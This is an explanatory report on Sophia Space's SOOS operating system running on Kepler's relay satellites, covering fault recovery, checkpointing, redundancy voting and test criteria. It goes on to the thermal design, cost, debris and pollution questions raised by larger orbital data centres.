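Starting a program on six GPUs in two servers on the ground is routine. If it fails, an engineer logs in, reads the error message, changes a setting and tries again. Ten attempts of five minutes each take less than an hour. If the engineer could reach a satellite only once per 95-minute orbit and made one attempt each time, the tenth attempt would come more than 14 hours after the first.

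Kepler's network can shorten these waits because a command can go up to whichever satellite is over a ground station and then travel by laser to its destination. But the engineer and SOOS then depend on the same links, so a wrong network setting could cut off both.

Nobody can visit a satellite to repair faulty software, so operators often keep the last working version of a program beside the new one and set a timer. If the new version does not report success before the timer runs out, the computer restarts with the old one. This is fairly simple with a container, because software outside the container can stop it and start another.

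Links to ground stations and customers' spacecraft also come and go from minute to minute, and software that assumes a permanent connection would treat each normal gap as a fault. Connections between neighbouring satellites may be fairly steady, since each satellite in Kepler's ring keeps the same two neighbours and the test links that Spicer and Lau reported lasted several hours.

Radiation causes too few faults to test recovery in a short trial. The rough rates for Orin processors and storage drives imply about 1.5 interruptions a year for six modules on two satellites, assuming one drive per satellite. The chance of any interruption during a month-long trial is only about one in eight. Sophia therefore has to cause faults deliberately to find out whether SOOS recovers from them.

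### From finding a computer to moving a job

Sophia has said more about what SOOS does than how it works, so the methods below are general practice for software that runs jobs on many computers.

The software first has to find out which computers are available. Every few seconds, each computer sends a short message with its free memory, workload and temperature. If several messages in a row from one computer fail to arrive, the software treats that computer as lost.

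It is hard to choose how long the software should wait before treating an unreachable satellite as failed. Two satellites may need up to 100 seconds to restore a laser link, so with a limit of ten seconds, the software would often mistake a broken link for a failed satellite and restart the job elsewhere while the original was still running. With a limit of two minutes, every real failure would delay the job by at least two minutes. In Kepler's ring, the software can also try to reach the neighbour the long way round, which takes less than half a second. If the neighbour replies, only the link has failed.

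Next, the software assigns each job to a module with enough free memory and power, preferably on the satellite that already holds the input. Suppose a 10 GB radar recording is on a satellite whose modules are all busy, while a neighbouring satellite has one free. Sending the recording there takes about 36 seconds on a good link. If a local module will be free in 20 seconds, the job should wait for it, but if the wait is ten minutes, the software should send the recording.

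Placement also depends on when links will be open, which operators can calculate in advance from the satellites' orbits. Suppose a customer's spacecraft will lose contact with the ring in 10 minutes and regain it 24 minutes later. One job takes eight minutes and produces new camera instructions for the spacecraft. Another takes five minutes and sends its result to the ground over a link that stays open. If the camera job runs first, both results arrive within 13 minutes. If it runs second, it finishes three minutes after the spacecraft's link closes, and the spacecraft cannot receive the instructions until minute 34.

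The software therefore needs a timetable of links. Network operators often prepare this on the ground. ESA's *ORQOS*, for example, describes a project to build control-centre software that schedules radio beams and laser links and directs traffic across a constellation. To plan around links automatically, SOOS would need access to the link scheduling that Kepler Communications offers its hardware customers, or at least to the timetable.

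A long job also has to save its progress on another satellite. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means that a failure destroys more work. If each save takes *C* seconds, the job saves every *T* seconds, and interruptions come every *M* seconds on average, the share of time lost is roughly

*C/T + T/(2M).*

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to interruptions, since on average an interruption comes halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when *T* = √(2*CM*).

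For a job with 8 GB of data to save, *C* is about 29 seconds over a 2.2 Gbit/s link. If only radiation interrupts the six modules, about once every eight months, the job should save roughly every ten hours. If Kepler also stops the job once a day to make room for an urgent government job, it should save about every 37 minutes. A ship detector needs to save only a few kilobytes, listing the finished tiles and the ships found so far, so it can save as often as needed.

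To move a job, the software pauses it, saves its progress, sends the saved data to the other satellite and starts the program there. It should delete the original only after confirming that the new copy is running. If both run at once, the customer may receive two results or, worse, the two copies may send conflicting commands to the same camera.

How long the move takes depends mostly on what the second satellite already has stored. If it has the program and an 8 GB language model, only the progress file has to be sent, and a drive that reads 2 GB a second loads the model into memory in four seconds. If it has neither, the model and a 5 GB container have to be sent first, which takes 47 seconds. Saving the exact state of a GPU in the middle of a calculation is difficult, so many programs save after each completed piece of work and repeat the unfinished piece after a move.

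### Running three copies and taking a vote

Saving progress protects a job from crashes but not from silent errors. To catch those, the software can run several copies of the job and compare the results. With three copies, it accepts an answer that at least two of them give.

Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. There are three ways to choose which two copies fail while the third works, and one way for all three to fail. The probability that at least two fail is therefore

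*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,*

or about 0.03%. In 10,000 jobs, a single copy would fail about 100 times, while a majority of the three would fail about three times. Even then, the customer would not always get a wrong answer. Two failed copies often give different results, which leaves no majority and tells the software to run the job again.

The vote requires three times as much computing. For short jobs, running two copies and adding a third only if they disagree uses less. With the same 1% failure rate, they disagree about 2% of the time, so the average job needs 2.02 runs instead of three. The third run delays the answer, though, so a missile warning system might run all three at once.

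The software should also allow for tiny differences when it compares results, or it will reject good ones. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different decimals, so two correct copies may place the same ship a fraction of a pixel apart.

The bigger problem with the calculation is that it assumes copies fail independently. Suppose each copy still fails 1% of the time, but one in ten of those failures has a cause that affects all three. The shared failures make the vote fail 0.1% of the time, and coincidental failures add about 0.02%. The total of 0.12% is four times the original estimate, and running more copies would hardly reduce it.

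Many faults on a satellite can affect all three copies at once. Three copies on one Orin share its memory and the core of its operating system. Three copies on different modules of the same satellite still share its power supply, and perhaps its storage. Putting each copy on a different satellite removes those problems, but a programming error or a poorly trained model would still affect all of them. For example, the first marine-anomaly software on Φsat-2 mistook normal sea for sediment, and three copies would have given the same wrong answer.

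The April plan uses only two satellites, so it cannot fully test a vote between them. One satellite has to run two of the three copies, and if it fails, the remaining copy has nothing to compare its answer with. Testing whether a vote survives the loss of any one satellite would need at least three satellites.

### What Sophia has said about SOOS

Sophia's chief executive, Rob DeMillo, described SOOS at an aerospace conference in January, three months before the agreement with Kepler. Aerospace America's *No Fans Needed* (2026) reports that SOOS schedules programs, manages heat, installs updates and security patches, and routes around failed tiles without human help. ServerNews' *Sophia Space запустила на спутниках Kepler ПО для орбитальных вычислений* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by DCD, also reports that the operating system has triple redundancy.

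Kepler's own platform has some of the same functions. The table compares these descriptions of SOOS with what Kepler Communications has announced.

| Function | SOOS | Kepler's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Find available computers | Monitors each tile's temperature and workload | Treats each satellite as a node on the network |
| Place jobs | Schedules programs and manages heat | Runs jobs on one satellite or several |
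| Plan around link times | No mention | Lets hardware customers schedule laser links |
| Save progress | No mention | No mention |
| Move work after a failure | Moves work from a failed tile or part of a tile | Moves work from an unavailable satellite |
| Compare copies | Triple redundancy, method not given | No mention |

"Triple redundancy" could mean that three copies of SOOS run at once and vote, or that the satellite stores three copies and starts a good one if another is damaged. Storing spare copies takes less computing power than running all three, and it is very effective against damaged files. A computer can usually recognise a damaged copy by its checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, so one good copy out of three is enough. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, all three are damaged only once in a million cases. But stored copies don't catch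 a wrong answer from a program that is already running.

Sophia designed these features for its own tiles, which would sit side by side in one structure. On Kepler's satellites, SOOS has the harder task of moving work over thousands of kilometres. Other features are difficult to test there. A program in an isolated container would not normally update the module's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, and Kepler is responsible for the satellite's cooling. SOOS could reduce heat by giving a hot module less work, but that would test only a small part of its heat management.

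The overlap with Kepler's platform also means that both systems might restart the same job in different places if a satellite fails. The simplest solution is for Kepler to assign SOOS a fixed set of modules and let it distribute work among them. The main benefit of SOOS for customers would then come later, if it lets them use Kepler's and Sophia's satellites as one system, which DeMillo gave as the longer-term aim.

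Some descriptions of SOOS are not evidence that it works in space. In 2025, Sophia and Armada, a company that makes small data centres for remote sites, announced the "availability" of a platform linking Armada's ground computers with TILE modules and SOOS. The platform included end-to-end encryption, according to EdgeIR's *Armada and Sophia Space launch earth-to-orbit edge AI platform*. But no TILE had flown, and SOOS did not reach orbit until the following year, so at most the ground part was available.

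### The November deployment

Sophia Space announced the deployment on the evening of 18 November, California time. Some reports date it 19 November because it was already the 19th further east. The company called it the first deployment of SOOS in space and said the software was on multiple Kepler satellites. That met the deadline set in April with about six weeks to spare.

EconoTimes reported that the company called the deployment an initial demonstration and did not identify the satellites or publish any measurements. The company also did not say whether it had tried weather forecasting or tracking objects in space, two applications named in the April announcement.

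Payload reported that SOOS had run on several processors on each of two spacecraft and had moved between them over a laser link. It also reported that Sophia had a customer and had extended its contract with Kepler. Sophia confirmed none of this in its announcement. The account is plausible because the number of spacecraft matches the April plan, but "several" processors on each could mean four to eight in total.

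It is also unclear what "moved" means, because Payload's account, as EconoTimes summarises it, fits three possibilities. In the simplest, one satellite sent a copy of SOOS to the other, which then started it. That would be useful for installing software, but only starting the program would be new, since Kepler's test satellites had already exchanged files by laser in 2024. A harder test would be to stop a job on one satellite and continue it on the other from its saved progress. The hardest would be to do this after an unexpected failure, without instructions from the ground.

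The contract extension is modest evidence that the first stage went well, because Payload reported in April that Kepler could expand Sophia's presence if the partnership succeeded. But companies also extend contracts when a test needs more time. ServerNews reports that Sophia plans to add functions to SOOS next and demonstrate more complex work spread across satellites, which suggests the first jobs were fairly simple.

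### How to judge whether the test is complete

The one clear target in the April plan is to start SOOS on six GPUs. A customer deciding whether to rely on the software would also want to know how quickly it moves jobs, whether it recovers from faults, how long it has run and whether it has done useful work. The table shows the public evidence on each point as of early December 2026.

| Criterion | What would meet it | Status |
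|---|---|---|
| Installation on more than one satellite | SOOS present on both spacecraft | Shown, according to Sophia |
| Start-up on all six GPUs | Each GPU accepts a job and returns a correct result | Several processors on each of two spacecraft reported by one outlet; exact number undisclosed |
| Job migration time | Time from pausing a job on one satellite to continuing it on the other | Movement of SOOS by laser reported by one outlet; time undisclosed |
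| Recovery from a forced fault | The job finishes correctly after someone deliberately disables part of the system | Undisclosed |
| Hours of operation | Total running time and number of crashes | Undisclosed |
| Real customer workload | A customer's job runs on its own data and returns a result it can use | A customer reported by one outlet; any job undisclosed |

To check start-up, Sophia should run the same job on all six GPUs and compare the results with those from an Orin on the ground. A message from each GPU that it is switched on would not be enough. The comparison would also catch a common installation problem, in which a program cannot reach the GPU and runs on the much slower CPU without reporting an error.

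Migration time means little without the size of the job and what was already stored on the second satellite. A small job could continue within ten seconds if the link is open and the software is installed. If the satellites have to connect and transfer 13 GB, two and a half minutes would be a good result. Sophia should also publish the slowest time from many attempts, since a customer with an urgent job cares more about the worst case than the average.

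Forced faults should include at least a stopped container, a module switched off in the middle of a job, and a laser link cut during a transfer, because each has a different effect. Stopping a container leaves the rest of the computer running, switching off a module erases everything in its memory, and cutting a link leaves two working satellites unable to reach each other directly.

One successful recovery would show that the method can work, but not that it is reliable. If SOOS recovers in all of *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Thirty successes in a row would put it below 10%, and 300 would put it below 1%. Engineers can run hundreds of trials on Orins on the ground, then repeat a few dozen in orbit to check that the results carry over.

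The same rule applies to running time. If SOOS ran for 30 days (720 hours) without a crash, Sophia could be fairly confident that crashes are more than 240 hours apart on average. That would be good enough for five-minute jobs that a customer can resubmit, but it would be weak evidence that SOOS could support a service that has to be ready to raise an alarm at any moment. Only hours when SOOS was doing work should count, because an idle program has fewer chances to fail.

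A customer workload could reveal problems that Sophia's own test jobs would miss, such as damaged input files, unusual software or results that arrive too late to use. SOOS could meet the April plan's technical target without one, because the plan did not require it. But a shared computing service needs repeat customers, and a paying customer's second or third job would be better evidence of demand than a signed contract.

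## Building larger orbital computers

A larger computer uses more power, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat. In orbit, heat can leave only as infrared light, so a larger computer needs a larger surface to radiate it from.

### How much heat a square metre sheds

A surface radiates

*P = εσAT⁴,*

where *P* is the heat it sheds in watts, *A* is its area in square metres and *T* is its temperature in kelvins (300 K is 27 °C). The emissivity, *ε*, compares the surface with a perfect radiator, which has an emissivity of 1. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, *σ*, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

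At 300 K and an emissivity of 0.9, one square metre of radiator surface radiates 413 W. The table shows the surface area needed at different radiator temperatures for four of the largest Orins and for a one-megawatt computer.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per m² | Area for four Orins (240 W) | Area for one megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C (273 K) | 284 W | 0.8 m² | 3,500 m² |
| 27 °C (300 K) | 413 W | 0.6 m² | 2,400 m² |
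| 60 °C (333 K) | 629 W | 0.4 m² | 1,600 m² |
| 80 °C (353 K) | 794 W | 0.3 m² | 1,300 m² |

Cooling is a minor problem for one of Kepler's satellites, whose Orin processors need less than a square metre of radiator area. A one-megawatt computer would need about a third of a football pitch of radiator area at 300 K.

Real radiators have to be somewhat larger because they also absorb heat, including infrared light from the Earth. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) calculates that, because of this light, the dark side of a panel 600 km up has to shed 402 W per square metre, compared with 368 W in deep space. With that extra 34 W, the megawatt computer at 300 K needs about 2,600 m² of radiator. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives a similar area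 of 2,500 m².

Sunlight adds much more heat, about 1,360 W per square metre in orbit. A white surface that absorbs 15% of that would take in about 200 W per square metre, half of what it radiates at 300 K. Engineers avoid this by placing radiators behind the solar panels or turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun. An edge-on radiator can emit heat from both faces, so it can be half the size.

A hotter radiator can be smaller and lighter, but the chips must run hotter still, because heat flows only from hot to cold and the temperature drops at each step from the chip to the radiator. According to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), hotter chips have shorter lives, less margin for timing errors and more leakage (current that flows through transistors even when they are switched off).

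Leakage can cancel the saving from a hotter radiator. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated the behaviour of Nvidia's Rubin, a large data-centre GPU, to different temperatures. They found that it would need 29% more energy for each token of text with coolant at 60 °C than at 45 °C. A radiator sheds only 20% more heat per square metre at the higher temperature, so the satellite would need about 7% more radiator and 29% more solar panel to produce the same amount of text. These figures still need experimental confirmation, and the authors are arguing for a cool design, but a hotter radiator clearly saves less than the formula alone suggests.

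### How Sophia's TILE works

*Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), the patent application behind Sophia Space's planned TILE module, describes a thin panel with these layers, starting from the sunlit side:

1. Solar cells, which can reach 100 °C or more.
2. A gap between two thin plastic films, which keeps most of that heat away from the electronics.
3. A flexible circuit board with processors, memory and power converters.
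4. A heat spreader, for example a sheet of graphite, which touches the chips and carries their heat sideways.
5. An aluminium radiator facing dark space.

According to Payload, a TILE measures one square metre, is one centimetre thick and carries four processors spaced far apart. In one example in the application, each tile generates 259 W. If the whole back surface radiates evenly, that power and the warmth from the Earth bring it to only about 2 °C. This helps explain why Rob DeMillo, Sophia's chief executive, told Aerospace America that the tiles would need some heating to keep their batteries and memory warm enough. On average, the radiator could handle more heat than the solar cells can supply.

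DeMillo told Payload that a TILE can use 92% of its energy for computing, compared with 66–72% for systems with active heat pumps. But the patent application assumes that a fifth of the solar power is lost in conversion before it reaches the processors, which would leave about 207 W, or 52 W for each of four Orins. Even 92% would not be a big improvement on the best data centres on the ground. Google and Meta use only 7–10% of their electricity for cooling, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) by Forethought, a research non-profit.

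The US patent office granted the patent on 14 July 2026 to Sophia and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which own it jointly. The patent protects the design but does not show that the design works in orbit. Pipeline's *New Patent for Space-Based Data Centers* reports that Sophia is also paying Caltech to research lightweight structures that unfold in space and ways to manage their heat. This research suggests that the largest arrays still need a good deal of invention.

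### Passive or pumped cooling

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a preliminary design in which pumped water carries 2 kW of heat from each computer to a separate radiator. The radiator weighs about 5 kg and measures 2 m by 3 m, so it sheds about 330 W per square metre. The electronics run at about 80 °C. The radiator sheds more heat per square metre than a TILE produces, but the design also needs separate solar panels, while a TILE uses the same area to collect sunlight and shed heat.

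Combining the two functions should save mass. Gaalema and colleagues propose a 150-tonne satellite made of panels similar to Sophia's, with 16 MW of computing, or about 9 kg per kilowatt. Turyshev estimates 34–59 kg per kilowatt for more conventional designs. However, the lower figure is closer to a target than a forecast, because Gaalema and colleagues assume custom versions of every main component, including solar cells, chips and radiators.

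Pumps also fail. In December 2013, astronauts made two spacewalks to replace a faulty pump module on the International Space Station. A data centre without a crew would not have that option. A leak can disable every chip on the same loop, so designers add spare pumps and separate loops, which add weight. With TILEs, a debris strike or a broken chip should affect only one tile or part of it, and Sophia's operating system could move the work elsewhere.

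But the pumped design's water and aluminium housing also shield the chips from radiation, and a panel one centimetre thick can offer much less shielding. DeMillo told Aerospace America that Sophia might replace the hardware about every six years because of damage from radiation and debris, although the company talks of a 30-year life for the whole data centre.

Passive cooling stops working when too much heat comes from one place. Suppose the heat spreader is a 1 mm sheet of graphite that conducts heat nearly four times as well as copper. A 60 W Orin in the middle of its own quarter of a tile would be about 9 °C hotter than the quarter's edge. A Rubin GPU uses 1,800 W, so at the same power per square metre it would need 7.5 m² of radiator. With the same graphite sheet, the chip would be roughly 500 °C hotter than the radiator's edge, which would destroy it. A sheet 25 times as thick would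 fix this, but it would weigh about 56 kg per square metre.

A vapour chamber, which is a flat, sealed container, can spread heat further, still without a pump. Liquid evaporates near the chip, condenses where the panel is cooler and returns through a wick. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a vapour chamber could spread 1 kW over a panel 1.7 m across with a temperature difference of about 5 °C. They estimate its practical reach at about a metre, which limits panel size. Chips that use several kilowatts would probably need pumps.

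Leon Alkalai, Sophia's founder, makes the opposite argument, telling GeekWire that bringing all the heat to a central cooling system becomes "almost impossible" above a certain power, while tiles can be added indefinitely. Adding tiles does avoid one very large cooling loop, but it does not let any single chip use more power, and it spreads the computer out. At the patent application's 278 W per square metre, 72 Rubin GPUs would need about 470 m² of tiles, whereas on the ground they fit in one rack.

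That distance matters less for inference than for training. Gaalema and colleagues calculate that 512 of their 1 kW panels could run a large language model for 256 users at once, producing 553 tokens a second for each. They consider such a satellite poorly suited to training.

### Sophia's next steps

Sophia plans to fly its first TILE, with four GPUs, on a Nova satellite from the manufacturer Apex in 2027. The company told Payload in February that the flight might slip to early 2028. In January, DeMillo expected to have products available in 2027, but by the summer Alkalai was telling GeekWire that sales would start in 2028. He expected a test constellation of four to six satellites to follow in 2029 or 2030.

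On 14 September, Sophia Space (2026) announced a $300 million "financing framework" with SLI, a company that leases aerospace equipment, for a larger constellation of ten satellites. *Sophia Space and SLI set the terms for a $300M deal* (Boyle, 2026) describes the plan as a long-term operating lease, in which SLI would normally own the satellites and Sophia would pay to use them.

Leasing would be attractive to a startup that has raised only $22 million, since each satellite would cost $30 million on average. But the framework sets terms for future financing, so it doesn't add to the money Sophia has already raised. A leasing company would also want evidence that the satellites will earn enough to cover the payments. The 2027 flight and customer contracts could provide much of that evidence.

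On 30 September, Sophia Space (2026) said it would work on infrastructure for orbital data centres with Redwire, an American aerospace company known for solar arrays that unroll in space. Redwire's experience is relevant because a large TILE array also has to fold up for launch. Still, an agreement to work together is much weaker evidence of progress than a hardware order. The Apex test is the firmest of Sophia's plans because it has a chosen satellite, a specific payload and a date.

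Sophia has in mind computers ranging from one tile on a customer's satellite to about 40 tiles flying beside it, and eventually about 2,500 tiles. If each tile has four Orins, the 40-tile version would carry 160, four times as many as Kepler's whole cluster.

DeMillo told Payload that the largest version would provide 1 MW and fit in the nose cone of a Falcon 9 rocket. Every tile would have to generate 400 W to reach 1 MW. At the 259 W given in the patent application, the array would generate only 0.65 MW. A Falcon 9 that lands its booster can lift about 17 tonnes to low orbit, so each tile, with its share of the supporting structure, would have to weigh less than 7 kg. The array's 10,000 Orins would have about the same rated speed as 700 H100s, which would be huge for a satellite in 2026 but small for an AI data centre.

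### Kepler's next satellites

Kepler raised $430 million on 30 November 2026, enough to fund its next step, a second tranche of relay satellites. It plans to equip them with 100 Gbit/s laser links and Vyoma's sensors for tracking objects in orbit, and to launch them in 2028 on Neutron, a new rocket from Rocket Lab. The launch date carries some risk because new rockets are often late.

Ten satellites every two years is slow growth for computing. With four modules each, they would add an average of 20 modules a year to Kepler's network. If satellites last five years, old ones would eventually retire as fast as new ones arrived, and the network would level off at about 25 satellites and 100 modules, which is fewer modules than one of Sophia's 40-tile arrays would have.

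Newer chips could help more than extra satellites. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, the successor to Orin, is rated nearly four times as fast as the largest Orin for 8-bit arithmetic. But it can draw up to 130 W, so four would use 520 W at full power, more than the 400 W average that Kepler advertises for payloads on its current satellites. Kepler would have to provide more power or run the chips more slowly.

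The links will improve faster than the computing. At 100 Gbit/s, a satellite could send a 1 GB image to its neighbour in 0.08 seconds, while the largest Orin takes about one second to search it for ships. Sharing images between satellites would then save time, but relaying the raw data to the ground would also become easier.

### What a large orbital data centre would cost

Large orbital data centres have to compete with those on the ground for customers. Their main attraction is power. A solar panel in a dusk-dawn orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought, and needs little battery storage. In many parts of the United States, connecting a new data centre to the grid can take five years.

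In May 2026, Forethought compared the five-year cost of 1 GW of computing in six scenarios. Computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in each. The model spreads the cost of buildings and power equipment on the ground over 20 years, but everything in orbit is replaced after five.

| Scenario | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
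| Ground, own power with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg, servers 17% lighter | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg, servers 54% lighter | $30.3 billion |

In this model, orbital data centres become competitive at a launch price of about $100/kg, while Forethought puts the current price at about $1,500/kg. Launch price matters so much because the chips cost the same in orbit as on the ground, and everything else for a data centre on the grid costs only about $12 billion. At 40 kg per kilowatt, near the low end of Turyshev's range, a 1 GW orbital data centre would weigh 40,000 tonnes. Launching that mass would cost $60 billion at $1,500/kg and $4 billion at $100/kg.

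Reaching $100/kg depends almost entirely on Starship, SpaceX's very large rocket. Forethought assumes that each Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million per flight to operate. If both stages fly ten times and the rocket carries 150 tonnes each time, a flight costs $14 million, or $93/kg. By early 2026, SpaceX had reused a booster but had not yet recovered and reused the upper stage, which must survive the heat of returning from orbit.

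Turyshev instead works out the most that launching and building the satellites could cost together. His condition for competing with the ground is

*(launch + building cost per kg) × kg per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ ground infrastructure cost per kilowatt.*

Ground infrastructure, such as power equipment and buildings, costs $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt in his analysis. To match that at 40 kg per kilowatt, an orbital computer could cost no more than $250–1,000/kg to build and launch, excluding communications and operations. A dedicated Falcon 9 launch costs about $3,400/kg at its public price. Even if Starship cut the launch price to $100/kg, companies would have to build satellites for $150–900/kg to stay within that limit, and many satellites today cost thousands of dollars per kilogram.

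Google's threshold is less demanding. Its Suncatcher team, which plans clusters of satellites carrying Google's AI chips, estimated that launch prices would have to fall below $200/kg by 2035, according to Scientific American. But that estimate compares launch costs with the cost of electricity on the ground and leaves out the cost of building the satellites, so the threshold for a complete data centre should be lower.

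Customers on the ground also have to send data up and get answers back. Turyshev measures this traffic in bits sent per joule of computing. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Rubin uses roughly 0.2 J per token. At that rate, a chatbot sends about 150 bits per joule, so a 1 GW data centre would need only about 150 Gbit/s for its answers. A ship detector on an Orin handles more than 100 million bits per joule, so running it in orbit makes sense only for images taken there.

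The analyses agree that large orbital data centres did not make economic sense at 2026 prices. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which draws on a study funded by the European Space Agency, concludes that they are technically feasible but not yet cost-competitive. Forethought expects them to provide little of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks they could become competitive within three to five years if Starship develops as planned and AI does not transform the economy first. Its growth scenarios range from about 4 GW in orbit during 2031 to 100 GW by the end of 2030, so the timing is very uncertain.

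The companies' plans do not settle the question. SpaceX has applied to launch a million data-centre satellites, but in its share prospectus it plans only a first test by 2028, according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Google plans to launch prototype Suncatcher satellites by 2027, which could test its chips and laser links but would not show what thousands of satellites would cost. Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for space, on 1 December 2026. This shows that a major supplier expects demand for data-centre chips in orbit, but the platform does not make them cheaper to launch.

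### Repair, debris and pollution

A technician can replace a broken GPU in minutes on the ground, but one in orbit usually stays broken, and the solar panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought takes a GPU failure rate of about 9% a year from a large Meta training run, which means that 38% of the original chips would have failed after five years. It proposes launching extra satellites to make up for these failures, and its estimate of orbital costs already includes 38% more launch and supporting hardware for this. The true loss could be lower, since resetting a chip clears some faults, or higher because of radiation.

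Robots could also replace failed parts, but *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* points out that removable units add mass and make it harder to carry heat away. Unless robots become cheap, it is probably better to replace small satellites whole, but a single structure of several megawatts would be too valuable to abandon over a few broken parts.

Debris is a stronger objection at the scale SpaceX proposes, a million satellites, or roughly 50 times the number now in orbit. Forethought replies that Starlink has had no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years. That record is reassuring for a small fleet, but it is statistically consistent with a rate as high as one failure per 9,000 satellite-years. At that rate, a million satellites would have about 110 such failures a year, and each could create more debris.

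The Starlink record also comes from a much emptier orbit. If satellites moved at random, 50 times as many would have 2,500 times as many close approaches. Operators can avoid most of these by coordinating orbits and steering, but they cannot steer dead satellites or debris. SpaceX already makes more than 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year. The 60 m by 60 m arrays in Sophia's patent application would also be hit far more often than an ordinary satellite because of their size, though most hits would be from tiny particles that might damage only one tile.

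Rocket exhaust pollutes the upper atmosphere, and satellites that burn up on re-entry leave metal particles, mostly aluminium oxide, that may damage the ozone layer. If a 1 GW data centre weighs 40,000 tonnes and lasts five years, about 8,000 tonnes of hardware would burn up each year. Meteoroids bring in a total mass of the same order of magnitude, but they contain far less aluminium.

Starcloud responds that a solar-powered data centre in space could have a tenth of the carbon emissions of one on the ground, Scientific American reports. Starcloud is selling the idea, and even if its estimate is right, it covers carbon dioxide, not particles. Using less aluminium in satellites would address the concern about particles more directly, although Sophia's current design uses aluminium for its radiators.

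### Which arguments apply to a small cluster

Turyshev treats processing data from space, and adding computers to a relay network, as separate from general computing and more credible as early uses. Kepler's cluster therefore does not have to beat a data centre on the ground at general computing. A relay satellite already has power, laser terminals and a launch to orbit, so revenue from the computers only has to cover the additional cost of including them.

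That cost is small even at today's prices. At Turyshev's 40 kg per kilowatt, four large Orins at full power account for about 10 kg of equipment. Launching it at $3,400/kg would cost about $33,000 per satellite, or $330,000 for all ten. Building and testing the equipment would cost more, and Turyshev's figure, which is for megawatt systems, may be too low for small ones. But the case for a small cluster depends on customers who need results sooner than a downlink can provide them, not on launch prices falling to $100/kg or the price of electricity on the ground.

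Repair is a problem for orbital computers of any size. If 9% of Kepler's forty modules failed each year, it would lose about 15 in five years, with new satellites arriving only every two years. Orins may well last longer than the GPUs in Meta's training run because they use much less power. Kepler also has to keep using ageing chips until a satellite retires, while customers on the ground can switch to new GPUs much sooner.

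Kepler's ten satellites weigh about three tonnes together, so they add little to debris or pollution. However, they fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, the kind that SpaceX and other companies want for their data centres, so Kepler could suffer from crowding caused mostly by others.

Cheap launches would help Kepler add satellites, but also help its competitors. A single satellite with 100 kW of computing would have about 40 times the power of all of Kepler's Orins combined. If such satellites accepted data by laser from other companies' spacecraft, Kepler would find it hard to compete on computing, and its relay network would be the more valuable part of its business.
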